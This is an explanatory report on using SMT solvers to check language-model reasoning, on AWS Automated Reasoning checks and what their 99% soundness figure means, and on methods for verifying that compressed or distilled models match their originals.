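| Model | StrategyQA | PrOntoQA | ProofWriter | FOLIO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
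| o3-mini | 78.3% / 79.8% | 100.0% / 99.8% | 88.9% / 94.2% | 94.5% / 50.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 82.9% / 67.2% | 100.0% / 45.0% | 80.6% / 58.0% | 93.3% / 59.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 85.8% / 77.6% | 99.4% / 74.4% | 94.2% / 49.4% | 92.5% / 52.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 71.9% / 53.6% | 98.2% / 90.0% | 49.0% / 66.6% | 90.1% / 56.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 67.6% / 45.0% | 99.8% / 99.8% | 40.6% / 75.4% | 90.2% / 73.2% |

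Direct answers did better than answers using Z3 in 15 of the 20 comparisons. Z3 helped most on ProofWriter, where the wording is rigid and the two Gemini models reasoned poorly on their own. DeepSeek-V3 had the largest loss with Z3, 55 points on PrOntoQA. On FOLIO, o3-mini lost 44.5 points. The paper's abstract describes this as a loss on factual tasks, although FOLIO tests logic. The direct scores on FOLIO are also high compared with those in other studies, so the losses there may be overstated.

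A later comparison, *Empirical Analysis of Chain-of-Thought and Solver-Augmented Large Language Models* (Wang, Seggoju and Paschke, 2026), used stronger models and simpler language, and allowed one attempt per problem with no repairs or voting. For GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek's reasoning model, using a solver changed average accuracy on three standard tests by less than 1 percentage point. The models already scored between 96% and 100% without it.

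The solver made more difference on longer arguments. The researchers generated problems that needed between 1 and 17 steps. Up to five steps, the two methods did about equally well. With a solver, accuracy was 5 points higher at 6–9 steps, 8 points higher at 10–13 and 14 points higher at 14–17. They also calculated how much accuracy each method retained:

retention = accuracy at 14–17 steps / accuracy at 1–2 steps

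Models kept 76.7% of their accuracy with a solver and 62.2% with chain of thought. Starting from 90% accuracy, for example, they would fall to about 69% and 56%. The solver's logic stays sound however long the argument is, so translation causes the decline with a solver. Wang and colleagues found that longer problems made it harder for models to reuse names consistently and apply rules to the right objects. On the standard tests, most errors with a solver came from defining the same concept twice.

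Adding more irrelevant rules and facts also lowered accuracy less with the solver (from 86.7% to 83.7%) than without it (from 83.0% to 77.0%). These problems suit a solver because a program generated them from formulas and the sentences are short and clear. These results and those on FOLIO suggest that a solver helps when the reasoning is long but the language is easy to translate. The models date from 2025, so newer ones may manage longer arguments without a solver.

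### Translating back and testing examples

Translating a formula back into ordinary language, as VERGE does, can reveal a mistranslation. The faulty rule about badges, ∀x (Badge(x) → Enter(x)), should come back as "Anyone with a badge can enter". A person or an LLM judge can then see that this differs from the original sentence, which made a badge necessary but not sufficient.

Brunello and colleagues describe a system that adds a solver to this process. A model translates the formula into English and then into a second formula, and an SMT solver tests whether the two formulas are equivalent. If they differ, an LLM judge looks for the cause. Comparing both the sentences and the formulas catches more errors than either comparison alone. If the model accurately translates the faulty rule about badges into English and back, the two formulas will match, and only the comparison of sentences can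 reveal the error. If the model silently corrects the rule when writing the English, the sentences will match but the formulas will differ. The survey does not measure how many errors the system finds.

Concrete examples are another way to test a translation, and there is better evidence for this method. In *Instantiation-based Formalization of Logical Reasoning Tasks using Language Models and Logical Solvers*, Raza and Milic-Frayling (2025) have a model write two examples for each rule, one that the rule should allow and one that it should forbid. Z3 then checks that, when combined with the rule, the first example is `sat` and the second is `unsat`.

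In one puzzle, Stacy does not repair any type of machine that Yolanda repairs. A faulty translation uses "there exists" instead of "for all":

```
∃m ¬(Repairs(Stacy, m) ∧ Repairs(Yolanda, m))
```

This formula only requires that there is some type of machine they don't both repair. The model's example of a forbidden case is both of them repairing televisions, but Z3 returns `sat` because the formula allows that as long as there is another type, such as radios, that they don't both repair. The failed example also shows the model what to fix. When "for all" replaces "there exists", the example becomes `unsat` and the rule passes.

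The researchers tested the method with GPT-4. An answer counts as verified if every rule passes its examples and the program meets basic requirements, such as producing a single answer.

| Test set | Accuracy, Logic-LM | Accuracy, new method | Share of answers verified | Verified answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law school puzzles | 43.0% | 71.3% | 21.7% | 94.0% |
| FOLIO | 78.9% | 80.9% | 25.0% | 98.0% |
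| Logical Deduction | 87.6% | 89.7% | 43.7% | 100% |
| PrOntoQA | 83.2% | 100% | 66.0% | 100% |
| ProofWriter | 79.7% | 98.0% | 75.2% | 98.7% |

After the researchers corrected errors in the datasets, all the verified answers were right, but on the law school puzzles the method verified only about one answer in five. The model writes examples only for rules already in the program, so premises left out of the program go untested. The same model also writes both the rules and the examples, so it may misread a sentence the same way both times.

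VERGE's comparison of several translations has the same weakness. In *Grammars of Formal Uncertainty*, Ganguly and colleagues measured how much the structure of a model's programs varies when it translates the same problem repeatedly. If the model chooses among several ways to build part of a program, with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy of that choice is:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

The entropy H is 0 if the model always makes the same choice and 1 if it picks each of two options half the time. To test whether high entropy predicts errors, the researchers used a score that is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for separating right programs from wrong ones perfectly. On ProofWriter, entropy scored 0.93 for o3-mini but 0.54 for Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. The high score is probably based on a handful of errors, because o3-mini was right about 94% of the time and the test used about 100 problems.

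### Repair and training

A solver's error messages can identify a missing bracket or an undeclared name, but not a reversed implication. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, proofs that needed repairs were often less reliable. When GPT-5 translated and proved FOLIO problems in separate stages, its answers were wrong 28% of the time if the proof worked on the first attempt and 40% of the time if it took two. Harder problems may explain some of this difference, and the 40% figure comes from few proofs.

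A solver can also identify translated rules that conflict, which indicates a translation error if the original rules were consistent. However, a mistranslated rule often doesn't conflict with any other rule, as in the badge example.

Training addresses the translator itself. In their work on Sequent-Prover, Ganguly and colleagues also compared training with simply prompting the original 4B model to revise its work, using 180 problems from six test sets:

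| Method | All four attempts right | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 39.5% | 110,900 |
| Original model with self-revision | 57.2% | 219,500 |
| Trained model | 74.3% | 66,900 |

Training therefore improved reliability more than revision did, and used less than a third as many tokens. But these figures measure only whether answers are correct, and a wrong formula can produce a correct answer. Ganguly and colleagues acknowledge that no automatic check can certify that a translation preserves meaning. Most tasks have no reference formula to compare with, and even when one exists, no algorithm can decide for every pair of first-order formulas whether they are equivalent.

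A poorly chosen measure of similarity between formulas can make training less effective. Brunello and colleagues describe an earlier system that rewarded a model partly for how often its formula and the reference formula had the same truth value. The score ignored quantifiers, so confusing "every" with "some" did not lower it.

### Human review

Experts can compare a formula with its source, but this takes a lot of time. In *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science*, Feng, Pu and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to translate most of a logic textbook into Lean. Human experts spent about six months of working time on the project, roughly three hours for each of the 327 textbook items in the final test set. They tracked more than 600 issues and rewrote about 30% of the major definitions, implicit assumptions and core theorems. A textbook is much harder to translate than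 a typical reasoning step, so these figures don't show how much review a step checker would need.

The agents often dropped assumptions when translating, in many cases because the book had stated them many pages earlier. In one case, they left a condition out of the rule for concluding that something is true of everything. The rule applies only if the proof assumed nothing special about the object it started with. Without that condition, someone could assume that x is even and conclude that every number is even. Lean accepted the faulty definition, and the automated checks missed the error. The agents got stuck on a later theorem and could not tell whether the proof was difficult or the definition was wrong. Human experts could trace the problem to the missing condition and correct it.

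Reviewers can save time by checking only doubtful cases. *ProofGap* (Xie, Hui and colleagues, 2026) used several language models to compare each formal statement with its source in a set of 26,116 proof steps from mathematics exercises. If any model flagged a possible error, a person made the final decision. This requires far less human work than checking everything, but nobody reviews an error that all the models miss.

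Experts also make mistakes when they translate sentences into logic. People wrote both the sentences and the formulas in FOLIO, and a theorem prover confirmed that the formulas led to the labelled answers. Brunello and colleagues still found many ambiguous or incorrect formulas in its validation set, and they report that these errors can substantially distort models' scores. Careful review is easier to justify when many answers depend on the same rules, because experts can check the formulas for those rules once, in advance.

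## Deployed systems that check answers against pre-written rules

Many companies have documents, such as a leave policy or refund terms, with rules that thousands of chatbot answers depend on. Automated Reasoning checks, a service from Amazon Web Services (AWS), translates such a document into logic once, then uses an SMT solver to check each answer against the resulting rules.

### From a document to rules

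According to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, a customer starts by uploading a document. Language models extract variables from it, such as the number of months someone has worked, and rules that connect them. The rules are written in a subset of SMT-LIB, and most should have an if-then form, according to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*. A "fidelity report" links each rule to the sentences it came from, so subject experts can review the rules without knowing formal logic.

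AWS's *Test an Automated Reasoning policy* recommends two kinds of tests. In the first, the service generates a situation that the rules allow, and a person decides whether it should be possible. This involves no translation of questions or answers, so any mistake must be in the rules. In the second, the customer writes a realistic question and answer, and the verdict they should receive. These tests also reveal translation errors, such as recording "2 years" as 2 months instead of 24.

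When the chatbot is in use, several language models translate each question and answer into premises, which are facts about the user's situation, and claims. The solver compares the translations, then tests the claims. The service can return seven verdicts:

| Verdict | Meaning | What AWS advises |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | The rules and premises entail the claim | Show the answer |
| Invalid | The rules and premises contradict the claim | Rewrite or block the answer |
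| Satisfiable | The claim is consistent but not entailed | Add the missing conditions or ask the user |
| Impossible | The premises conflict with the rules, or the rules with one another | Look for the contradiction |
| Translation ambiguous | The translations disagree too much | Ask the user, or describe the variables better |
| Too complex | The input exceeds the processing limits | Shorten the input or simplify the rules |
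| No translations | Some or all of the text does not fit the variables | Add variables if the text is relevant |

The service tests for "impossible" before "valid", so a claim cannot pass just because the premises contradict the rules. The service only reports its findings, and the customer's software controls whether the answer is shown. AWS's *Integrate Automated Reasoning checks in your application* warns that if a developer forgets to mark the text for checking, some types of request succeed without any check or error message.

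### A question about parental leave

In an example from AWS, a full-time employee with 18 months of service asks whether they can take parental leave, and the chatbot says yes. The policy has one relevant rule. In SMT-LIB, with a shortened variable name, the check looks like this:

```
(declare-const isFullTime Bool)
(declare-const tenureMonths Int)
(declare-const eligible Bool)
(assert (=> (and isFullTime (> tenureMonths 12)) eligible))  ; rule
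(assert isFullTime)                    ; premise
(assert (= tenureMonths 18))           ; premise
(check-sat)                            ; sat: no contradiction

(push 1)
(assert (not eligible))                ; the claim, negated
(check-sat)                            ; unsat: the claim is valid
(pop 1)
```

If the employee had worked there for only 3 months, "yes" should be wrong. But the rule says who is eligible without saying that nobody else is, so the verdict would be "satisfiable". AWS uses this case to show how generated situations help. A reviewer who sees an eligible employee with 3 months of service can reject the situation, which reveals a missing rule:

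```
(assert (=> eligible (and isFullTime (> tenureMonths 12))))
```

With both rules in place, the verdict is "invalid". The reviewer also has to check whether exactly 12 months is enough, because AWS's documentation gives the requirement as more than 12 months on one page and as "12+ months" on another. The second rule would deny leave to someone with exactly 12 months.

### How the translations have to agree

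*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025) describes the research behind the service and reports soundness above 99%. The details and figures below come from a later version of the paper, by An, Bayless and colleagues, most of whom work at AWS.

Three language models translate the same text. Each claim, together with its premises, gets a confidence score equal to the share of translations that entail it. By default, all three translations must entail it, whereas VERGE needs only two matching translations.

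Suppose two models translate the leave answer as "if full-time with 18 months, then eligible", while the third leaves out "full-time". The third version is stronger and entails the other, so all three translations support the weaker one. Only the third translation supports the stronger version, so the service adds a verdict of "translation ambiguous". As in VERGE, comparing translations cannot detect a mistake that they all share.

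### What 99% soundness means

An and colleagues define soundness as:

soundness = 1 − wrong approvals / all decisions

They tested the service on questions about 59 policy documents, using rules that nobody had reviewed. The 563 question-and-answer pairs include 377 valid answers. Most of the other 186 are valid answers that the researchers altered, for example by removing a condition or reversing a yes or no. They ran every pair three times, for a total of 1,689 decisions:

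| | Approved | Not approved |
|---|---|---|
| Valid answers | 169 | 962 |
| Other answers | 10 | 548 |

The service made 10 wrong approvals in 1,689 decisions, which gives a soundness of 99.4%. But it confirmed only 14.9% of the valid answers, and 5.6% of its 179 approvals were wrong. That error rate is uncertain because the service checked each pair three times, so the 10 errors may come from as few as four different answers.

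Soundness rewards a checker for approving very little. One that never approves anything scores 100%, and one that approves 179 of these answers at random would score about 96.5%. An and colleagues acknowledge that the measure rewards abstention and report the share of valid answers confirmed alongside it. They chose soundness because their customers want to know how often any given request will lead to a wrong approval. Someone reading an approved answer needs to know how often approvals are wrong, and that depends on how many wrong answers the chatbot produces in the first place. If the service kept the same error rates, 1,000 answers would give these results:

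| Wrong answers before checking | Wrong answers approved | Right answers approved | Share of approvals that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.9 | 142 | 0.6% |
| 100 | 1.8 | 134 | 1.3% |
| 330 (as in the test) | 5.9 | 100 | 5.6% |
| 500 | 9.0 | 75 | 10.7% |

An approval is therefore useful evidence, especially if the chatbot is usually right, but most right answers never receive one.

The alternatives in the study show how much the choice of measure matters:

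| Method | Soundness | Share of approvals that were wrong | Valid answers confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Reasoning checks, three translations agree | 99.4% | 5.6% | 14.9% |
| Automated Reasoning checks, one translation | 98.4% | 7.8% | 28.0% |
| Three LLM judges agree | 98.2% | 7.6% | 32.4% |
| One LLM judge with extended reasoning | 97.1% | 7.3% | 55.0% |
| LINC | 99.9% | 1.3% | 6.6% |

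The single judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, confirmed almost four times as many valid answers as the service did, and its approvals were wrong only slightly more often. But the solver-based service lets a customer trace an approval to particular rules and check the logic independently.

A solver can also find possibilities that a language model judge misses. In one example, a chatbot tells a senior citizen that $35.40 is not enough to enter a park in the low season. Entry costs $35.75 with the full senior discount, but the park also sells credit at 60 cents per dollar. Using credit reduces the discount, but a visitor who buys $15 of credit for $9 can get in for about $35.34. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 both approved the chatbot's answer. The service returned "satisfiable", with a case in which the visitor gets in.

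Amazon's marketing describes the service's reliability in broader terms. In its 2024 preview notice, *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails now supports Automated Reasoning checks (Preview)*, AWS promised "a verifiable proof" that a response is accurate. The 99% in the title of its launch post, *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025), is close to the soundness in the paper. But accuracy in the usual sense, the share of all decisions that were correct, was 42.4% in the paper's test.

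### What human review and revision add

An and colleagues also had people review the rules extracted from Ryanair's refund policy. Before the review, the service approved 13 of 62 test answers, two of them wrongly. Afterwards it approved 20, all correctly, and the share of valid answers it approved rose from 25% to 45.5%. Only about a third of the tests were new to the reviewers, and 20 correct approvals are too few to rule out an error rate of 10%.

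The review took several hours of work. One problem was that the policy first denies refunds to passengers who did not take a flight that operated, then lists exceptions later in the document. The extracted rules treated both parts as absolute:

```
(=> (and didFlightOperate (not didPassengerTravel))
    (not isRefundEligible))
(=> (= flightDisruptionReason DENIED_BOARDING)
    isRefundEligible)
```

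These rules contradict each other when the airline has refused to let a passenger board, so the service returned "impossible" for a correct answer. Other problems were in the policy itself. It offers a refund for a delay of at least five hours but does not make clear whether passengers who still took the flight can claim one, so someone who knows the airline's intention has to decide.

Large documents need much more review. A 274-page document produced 1,467 rules and 1,968 variables.

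The service's feedback can also help a chatbot revise its answers. With reviewed policies from six businesses, the share of answers rated "valid" rose from 9% to 46% after three rounds. On the larger test set, where nobody had reviewed the rules, it rose only from 10.5% to 19.2% after three rounds and to 23.6% after ten. The service itself assigned these ratings. The published scores imply that a panel of three LLM judges rejected about four in ten of the revised answers that the service passed, although the panel rejects many valid answers too. On 14 questions that the documents could not answer, the service passed one answer revised using its feedback, while the panel passed nine revised using its own.

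### Rules as instructions for a financial assistant

When Amazon announced the service, Peter van der Putten, an AI researcher at Leiden University and the software company Pegasystems, asked why the chatbot doesn't have access to the rules in the first place, according to ITPro's *AWS wants to drastically cut down AI hallucinations*. *VERAFI* (Akinfaderin and Subramanian, 2025), a study for a 2026 workshop, tested a similar idea. The researchers used Amazon's service to write more than 80 rules about accounting and financial reporting, such as "return on assets is net income divided by average total assets". They put rules from this set in the prompt of an assistant that answers questions about company filings. Although the paper's title calls the system "verified", no solver checks its answers.

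| System | Factually correct |
|---|---|
| Document search alone | 52.4% |
| With a calculator, Python and web search | 90.4% |
| With those tools and the rules | 94.7% |

Most of the gain came from the tools. The test seems to have had only about 21 questions, because the share of questions for which the search found a relevant document is always a multiple of 1/21. If so, the rules improved the score by about one question. An LLM judge graded the answers. The prompt with the rules also told the assistant to verify its calculations, and that instruction alone may have helped. The study therefore provides little evidence that the rules help and none about solver checks.

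### Evidence from users and outsiders

AWS News' *How Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock transform generative AI compliance* (2026) summarizes customer results that Amazon published. Amazon Logistics cut an engineering review from 8 hours to minutes, and the carmaker Lucid Motors cut financial forecasting from weeks to less than a minute. These figures measure speed, not how often the service approved a wrong answer or failed to approve a right one.

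Evidence from outside Amazon is scarce and mostly opinion. After trying the service, the consultancy tecRacer wrote in *The cure?* (2025) that using it against false statements by chatbots is "complicated". Van der Putten told ITPro that it could be very useful in narrow areas with known rules but is no "silver bullet".

### What fixed rules leave unchecked

Amazon's service applies the same general rules to every answer, whereas VeriCoT lets a language model propose premises for each chain. Only the question and answer need a new translation each time, so reviewers can correct mistakes in the rules, such as a reversed implication, before anyone uses the chatbot.

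The service cannot check anything that the rules have no variable for. AWS gives the example of a student who says they can hand in homework late because they have a fake doctor's note. If no variable records whether a note is fake, the service may judge the claim "valid". It will probably list "fake doctor's note" as untranslated, but the customer's software has to look for that warning. AWS's sample code for combining verdicts ranks "no translations" as less serious than "valid", so an answer with one valid claim and one untranslated part is rated "valid" overall.

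Facts about the user can also come from the chatbot. Suppose an employee mentions 18 months of service but not whether they work full-time, and the chatbot replies, "Since you work full-time, you can take leave." An and colleagues show that the service can translate a "since" clause in an answer as a premise. It would then rate "you can take leave" as valid even if the employee works part-time. The service lists the premises with its verdict, so the customer's software could compare them with what the employee said.

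Finally, the service checks whether a claim follows from the rules, not whether the chatbot's argument supports it. Suppose the chatbot tells a full-time employee with 18 months of service that they can take leave because their manager likes them. The claim that they can take leave passes because it follows from the leave rule. The service doesn't check the bad reason because the policy has no variable for a manager's opinion. If a chatbot works through several steps before answering, the service checks only the text the developer submits, which may not include those steps.

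## How checking steps differs from verifying a distilled or compressed model

Large language models are expensive to run, so companies often replace them with cheaper versions. They may compress a model by storing its weights at lower precision (quantization) or removing some of the weights (pruning), or they may train a smaller model on the larger one's outputs (distillation). Before switching, they need to know whether the cheaper model behaves like the original. Testing this is also called verification, but a step checker instead tests whether a conclusion follows from its premises.

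| | Step checker | Verifier of a compressed or distilled model |
|---|---|---|
| Object | A reasoning step or a chain of steps | Two models, or the file that contains one |
| Specification | The premises entail the step | The new model matches the original, exactly or within a stated limit |
| Method | Translate the text into formulas and run a solver | Compare answers, calculate limits on the difference, run a solver on both networks, or rebuild the file |
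| Guarantee | The step's formula follows from the premises' formulas | Depending on the method, similar average accuracy, similar outputs for most or all inputs in a range, or an identical file |
| Typical failure | A formula misstates its sentence | The test covers too few inputs, or the network is too large for a proof |

Developers may also use "verifier" to mean a small distilled model that judges other models' answers, but such a model is an LLM judge and fits neither column.

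### Equivalent models can share a mistake

Suppose a model gives the invalid argument that 7 is not even because it is not divisible by 4. If a compressed version writes exactly the same text in response to every question, the two models are equivalent, so the compressed version would pass an equivalence test. A step checker, however, would reject this step from both models.

Now suppose the new model's reasoning is that even numbers leave no remainder when divided by 2, that 7 leaves a remainder of 1, and that 7 is therefore not even. Every step passes, but the models are not equivalent. They may even give different answers about 6, because the original's reasoning leads to "6 is not even". The new model would then fail the equivalence test because it does not repeat the original's mistake.

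### Similar scores can hide different answers

Developers usually compare a compressed model with its original by giving both the same benchmark. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, examined how much a similar score shows. In one test, two quantization methods, GPTQ and AWQ, each reduced the weights of Qwen2.5-7B to 4 bits. Both versions then answered the same 1,000 grade-school math problems from the GSM8K benchmark. Singh repeated the test with five samples of calibration text, which the methods use to decide how to round the weights. The table shows the average results, with some cells calculated from the published figures:

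| | AWQ right | AWQ wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTQ right | 65.16% | 9.12% | 74.28% |
| GPTQ wrong | 8.54% | 17.18% | 25.72% |
| Total | 73.70% | 26.30% | 100% |

The two scores differ by 0.58 percentage points, but the versions got different results on 17.66% of the problems. Most of these differences cancel out in the scores because each version solved many problems that the other got wrong.

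This was the most extreme of eight tests, and it compared two compressed versions with each other. Singh also collected 1,707 public comparisons between compressed models and their originals. The median change in accuracy was 2.2 points, while the median share of questions whose result changed was 12%. In 128 comparisons, the two models had identical scores even though some individual results differed. For recent releases from one vendor, the median share of changed results was lower, at 4.8%.

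A test that finds no significant difference does not prove equivalence, because a small test can miss a large difference. To support a claim of equivalence, developers should first choose a margin, such as 2 points, and then show that the true difference in accuracy lies within it. With the error rates that Singh uses, the number of questions needed is approximately:

n = 6.18 × d / m²

Here d is the share of questions on which the two models' results differ, and m is the margin. The constant is set for a 5% chance of wrongly declaring equivalence and an 80% chance of confirming it if the models are equally accurate. For the GPTQ and AWQ versions, d is 0.1766 and m is 0.02, so the test needs 2,730 questions. It had only 1,000, too few to support a claim of equivalence at that margin, but this does not show that the two versions differ in accuracy.

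Singh then audited 16 published claims that a compressed model matches its original. None came with a margin set in advance or the question-by-question results needed to recheck it. Singh estimated that 10 of the 11 claims with enough detail to assess were based on enough questions for a 2-point margin. The main problem was therefore that outsiders could not repeat the comparison.

### The same solver with different formulas

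A benchmark tests only the questions it contains, but a solver can sometimes prove that two networks agree on every input in a range. The solver searches that range for an input on which the networks differ, and `unsat` means that none exists. The variables in such a proof stand for the networks' input, internal values and outputs, whereas in a step checker they stand for things in the text, such as Charlie's age.

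For example, suppose a tiny network multiplies its input by 1.04, subtracts 1, and replaces any negative result with 0. This last operation, called ReLU, is common in neural networks. A compressed version rounds 1.04 to 1. The script compares the two for inputs from 0 to 4:

```
(declare-const x Real)     ; the input to both networks
(declare-const y1 Real)    ; the original's output
(declare-const y2 Real)    ; the compressed version's output
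(assert (and (<= 0.0 x) (<= x 4.0)))
(assert (= y1 (ite (> (* 1.04 x) 1.0) (- (* 1.04 x) 1.0) 0.0)))
(assert (= y2 (ite (> x 1.0) (- x 1.0) 0.0)))

(push 1)                   ; are the outputs ever more than 0.2 apart?
(assert (or (> (- y1 y2) 0.2) (> (- y2 y1) 0.2)))
(check-sat)                ; unsat
(pop 1)

(push 1)                   ; is only one output ever positive?
(assert (not (= (> y1 0.0) (> y2 0.0))))
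(check-sat)                ; sat, for example x = 0.98
(pop 1)
```

The first verdict proves that the outputs never differ by more than 0.2. Researchers call this ε-equivalence, where ε is the largest difference allowed. But ε-equivalent networks can still give different answers. If a positive output means "yes" and 0 means "no", then for an input of 0.98 the original's output of about 0.02 means "yes", while the compressed version's output of 0 means "no". Networks that choose among several classes are called top-1 equivalent if they always choose the same class.

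A program can generate these formulas directly from the weights, which avoids errors in translating from ordinary language. The main obstacle is the size of the networks. In *On Neural Network Equivalence Checking using SMT Solvers*, Eleftheriadis, Kekatos and colleagues (2022) used Z3 to compare small networks that recognize handwritten digits. For two networks with more than 150,000 parameters each, Z3 found an input that they classified differently in about two minutes. Proving equivalence was much harder than finding differences. When the researchers changed two of the 7,960 parameters in their smallest network, Z3 could not determine within ten minutes whether the old and new versions were equivalent by any of the three definitions tested.

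Larger networks are hard to compare even in theory. Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues (2021), in *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks*, proved that checking ε-equivalence is coNP-complete, which means finding a counterexample is NP-complete. Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, proved the same for top-1 equivalence.

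Their 2024 tool, VeryDiff, calculates the range of possible values in each network and, at every layer, also tracks the difference between the two networks. Tracking the difference directly gives tighter limits than comparing the two ranges afterwards. In the tiny example, the original's output lies between 0 and 3.16 and the compressed version's between 0 and 3. Those ranges alone would allow a difference of 3.16. But the weights differ by only 0.04 and the input is at most 4, so the results before ReLU differ by at most 0.16, and ReLU cannot increase that difference. In a network with several layers, each layer's calculation before ReLU changes the difference as follows:

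new difference = change in weights × original's values + new weights × previous difference

Any change in the constants the layer adds also counts. On pruned networks that classify particle jets for CERN, VeryDiff was typically more than 300 times as fast as a leading general-purpose verifier. VeryDiff did not help with top-1 equivalence, because a tiny difference can change the answer when two classes have nearly equal scores. The researchers therefore propose a definition of equivalence that takes a network's confidence into account. In the tiny example, the two versions give the same answer whenever the original's output is 0 or above 0.04.

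### Guarantees for most inputs

A single rare input can prevent a proof that covers every input. *SimCert* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) requires only that the two outputs differ by at most ε for at least a share γ of the inputs in a region. If γ is 99.99%, the outputs may differ by more than ε for up to one input in 10,000.

SimCert first calculates upper and lower limits on the difference, layer by layer, much as VeryDiff does. It then calculates how often those limits could exceed ε. PROVEN, an earlier tool, does this with Hoeffding's inequality, which considers only the range of possible values. SimCert uses Bernstein's inequality, which also considers their variance σ². If Z is a random quantity whose largest deviation from its mean is M, then for any positive t:

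P(Z − mean ≥ t) ≤ exp(−t² / (2σ² + 2Mt/3))

Compression usually changes a network's outputs only slightly, so the variance is small and Bernstein's inequality often gives a stronger guarantee.

Li and colleagues give an example in which the input x is equally likely to be anywhere from −1 to 1. The difference between the networks is at least 0.09x − 0.45 and at most 0.03x + 0.40, and the goal is to bound how often it stays within 0.5 of zero. Hoeffding's inequality guarantees this for 13.9% of the values of x and Bernstein's for 23.6%. Both figures are very cautious. A direct calculation gives at least 77.8%, because the upper limit never exceeds 0.43 and the lower limit falls below −0.5 only when x is less than about −0.56. That calculation is much harder when the input has thousands of values, as an image does.

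The researchers tested SimCert on networks that classify small photographs, varying 30 pixels at a time. After they pruned one network by 5%, SimCert certified pixel changes of up to 0.372 on a scale from 0 to 1, for an ε of 0.075 and a γ of 99.99%. PROVEN reached 0.330, and a method that covers every input reached 0.310. Giving up certainty for 0.01% of inputs therefore extended the certified range by about a fifth.

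SimCert's calculation assumes that the inputs vary independently, but neighboring pixels in real photographs usually have similar values. The share of real photographs on which the networks agree may therefore differ from γ. SimCert also works only on feedforward networks, which pass data through a fixed series of layers. Li and colleagues leave distillation and Transformers, the design behind most language models, to future work.

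### Proofs about part of a language model

*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) applied solver-based proofs to part of a language model about the size of GPT-2, a small model from 2019. The task was to choose a single or double closing quotation mark to match the opening one. Somani first removed the model's normalization layers, whose division and square roots are hard for a solver to handle. An attention head selects which earlier words to use. Somani replaced its learned selection rule with a short explicit program and trained only the parameters attached to that program.

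Somani calls this "verified distillation", although it changes a model's internal workings instead of training a second model on its outputs. The result was a circuit, meaning a small part of the network that performs one task, with only three connections. The proofs cover 1,280 listed prompts and establish four properties:

- The circuit chooses the same quotation mark as a simple reference program on every prompt.
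- Changing irrelevant content in a prompt does not affect the choice.
- Removing any of the three connections changes the choice on some prompts.
- Changing the values just before the output by up to 0.01 never changes the choice.

Running the model on all 1,280 prompts would be enough to check its choices. Proof matters more for the last property, because that property covers infinitely many possible changes. All four proofs apply only to the modified circuit's choice between two quotation marks. Somani also reports that the circuit fails on an input outside the 1,280 prompts.

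The experiments also show that matching outputs do not prove that a compressed or distilled model reaches its answers in the same way as the original. In earlier attempts, Somani installed programs in place of two attention heads and retrained the whole model. The retrained model made the right choices, but it made the same choices when the programs were removed. It had another way to do the task, most of which existed before the retraining. With both original heads turned off, the model still chose correctly on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts.

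### Whether a file came from the stated original

Users often download compressed models from someone other than the original developer. A digital signature can show who published a file, but not whether the publisher tampered with the model. Someone can check that a file came from the stated original by repeating the compression and seeing whether the result matches the file bit for bit.

*What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined 198 of the most downloaded repositories of models in GGUF, a popular format for running compressed models locally. None recorded everything needed to repeat the compression, partly because the format has no field for details of the software build. Liu and Tsai then tried to recreate eight files from four repositories, but the published information was enough for only one. They could recreate seven on a standard PC processor after working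 out two missing settings: the precision used for each part of the network, and whether the computer rounded after each multiplication or only after adding the next number.

An identical file shows that the publisher followed the stated process, but not that the model works well. If the original model contains malicious behavior, the compressed version can inherit it and still pass the check. *Broken on Arrival* (2026) studies a separate problem: some compressed models in public repositories do not work at all.

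When a company offers a model over the internet, users can't inspect the model file. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a statistical way to check which model they are getting. For each prompt, the tester gets one response from the service and several from a trusted copy of the model, then ranks the service's response among the others. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely, so an uneven pattern over many prompts suggests that the service uses a different model or a compressed version. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes a simpler approach, in which the developer publishes benchmark scores and a testing tool so that users can check other companies' versions of its models.

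Cryptography can provide stronger evidence about what a service computed. *Sable* (2026) presents a way to prove that an output came from an exactly specified computation. That computation differs from the original 16-bit model, and the proof does not show how accurate it is, so the paper compares the two on benchmarks.

### Training on approved reasoning

Developers can use a solver to choose training data for a distilled model, as with Sequent-Prover, which was trained on another model's successful attempts to use Z3. Even if a reasoning chain passes the solver's check, a model trained on it may still reason incorrectly, because the check covers only that chain.

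Suppose every approved chain infers "not Q" from the premises "Q only if P" and "not P". Each inference is valid, but the student might learn to write "not Q" whenever it sees "not P", and would then make the mistake about the number 7. In the VeriCoT experiments, fine-tuning a small model on chains that passed the checker barely changed the model's own pass rate on biomedical questions.

The student's own steps therefore need checking. If the student is also supposed to match its teacher, checking that requires a separate comparison of the two. Some distillation studies don't make this comparison. *Capability Scaling-Down Laws for LLM Compression* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares a trained student with the same student before training. This shows whether the training helped, but not how closely the student matches its teacher.

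### Checking both models' steps

Step checks could also show differences that a comparison of final answers misses. Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues (2026), in *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer*, found that heavily quantized models often kept reasoning after they had reached the right answer. In up to 52% of their failures, the right answer appeared in the intermediate steps but not as the final answer. Comparing final answers does not distinguish these failures from those caused by faulty reasoning. *Quantization Meets Reasoning* (2025) looked at problems that the original models solved and their quantized versions did not. Mistakes in choosing a method or carrying it out, such as arithmetic errors, made up a larger share of these failures than of the original models' failures.

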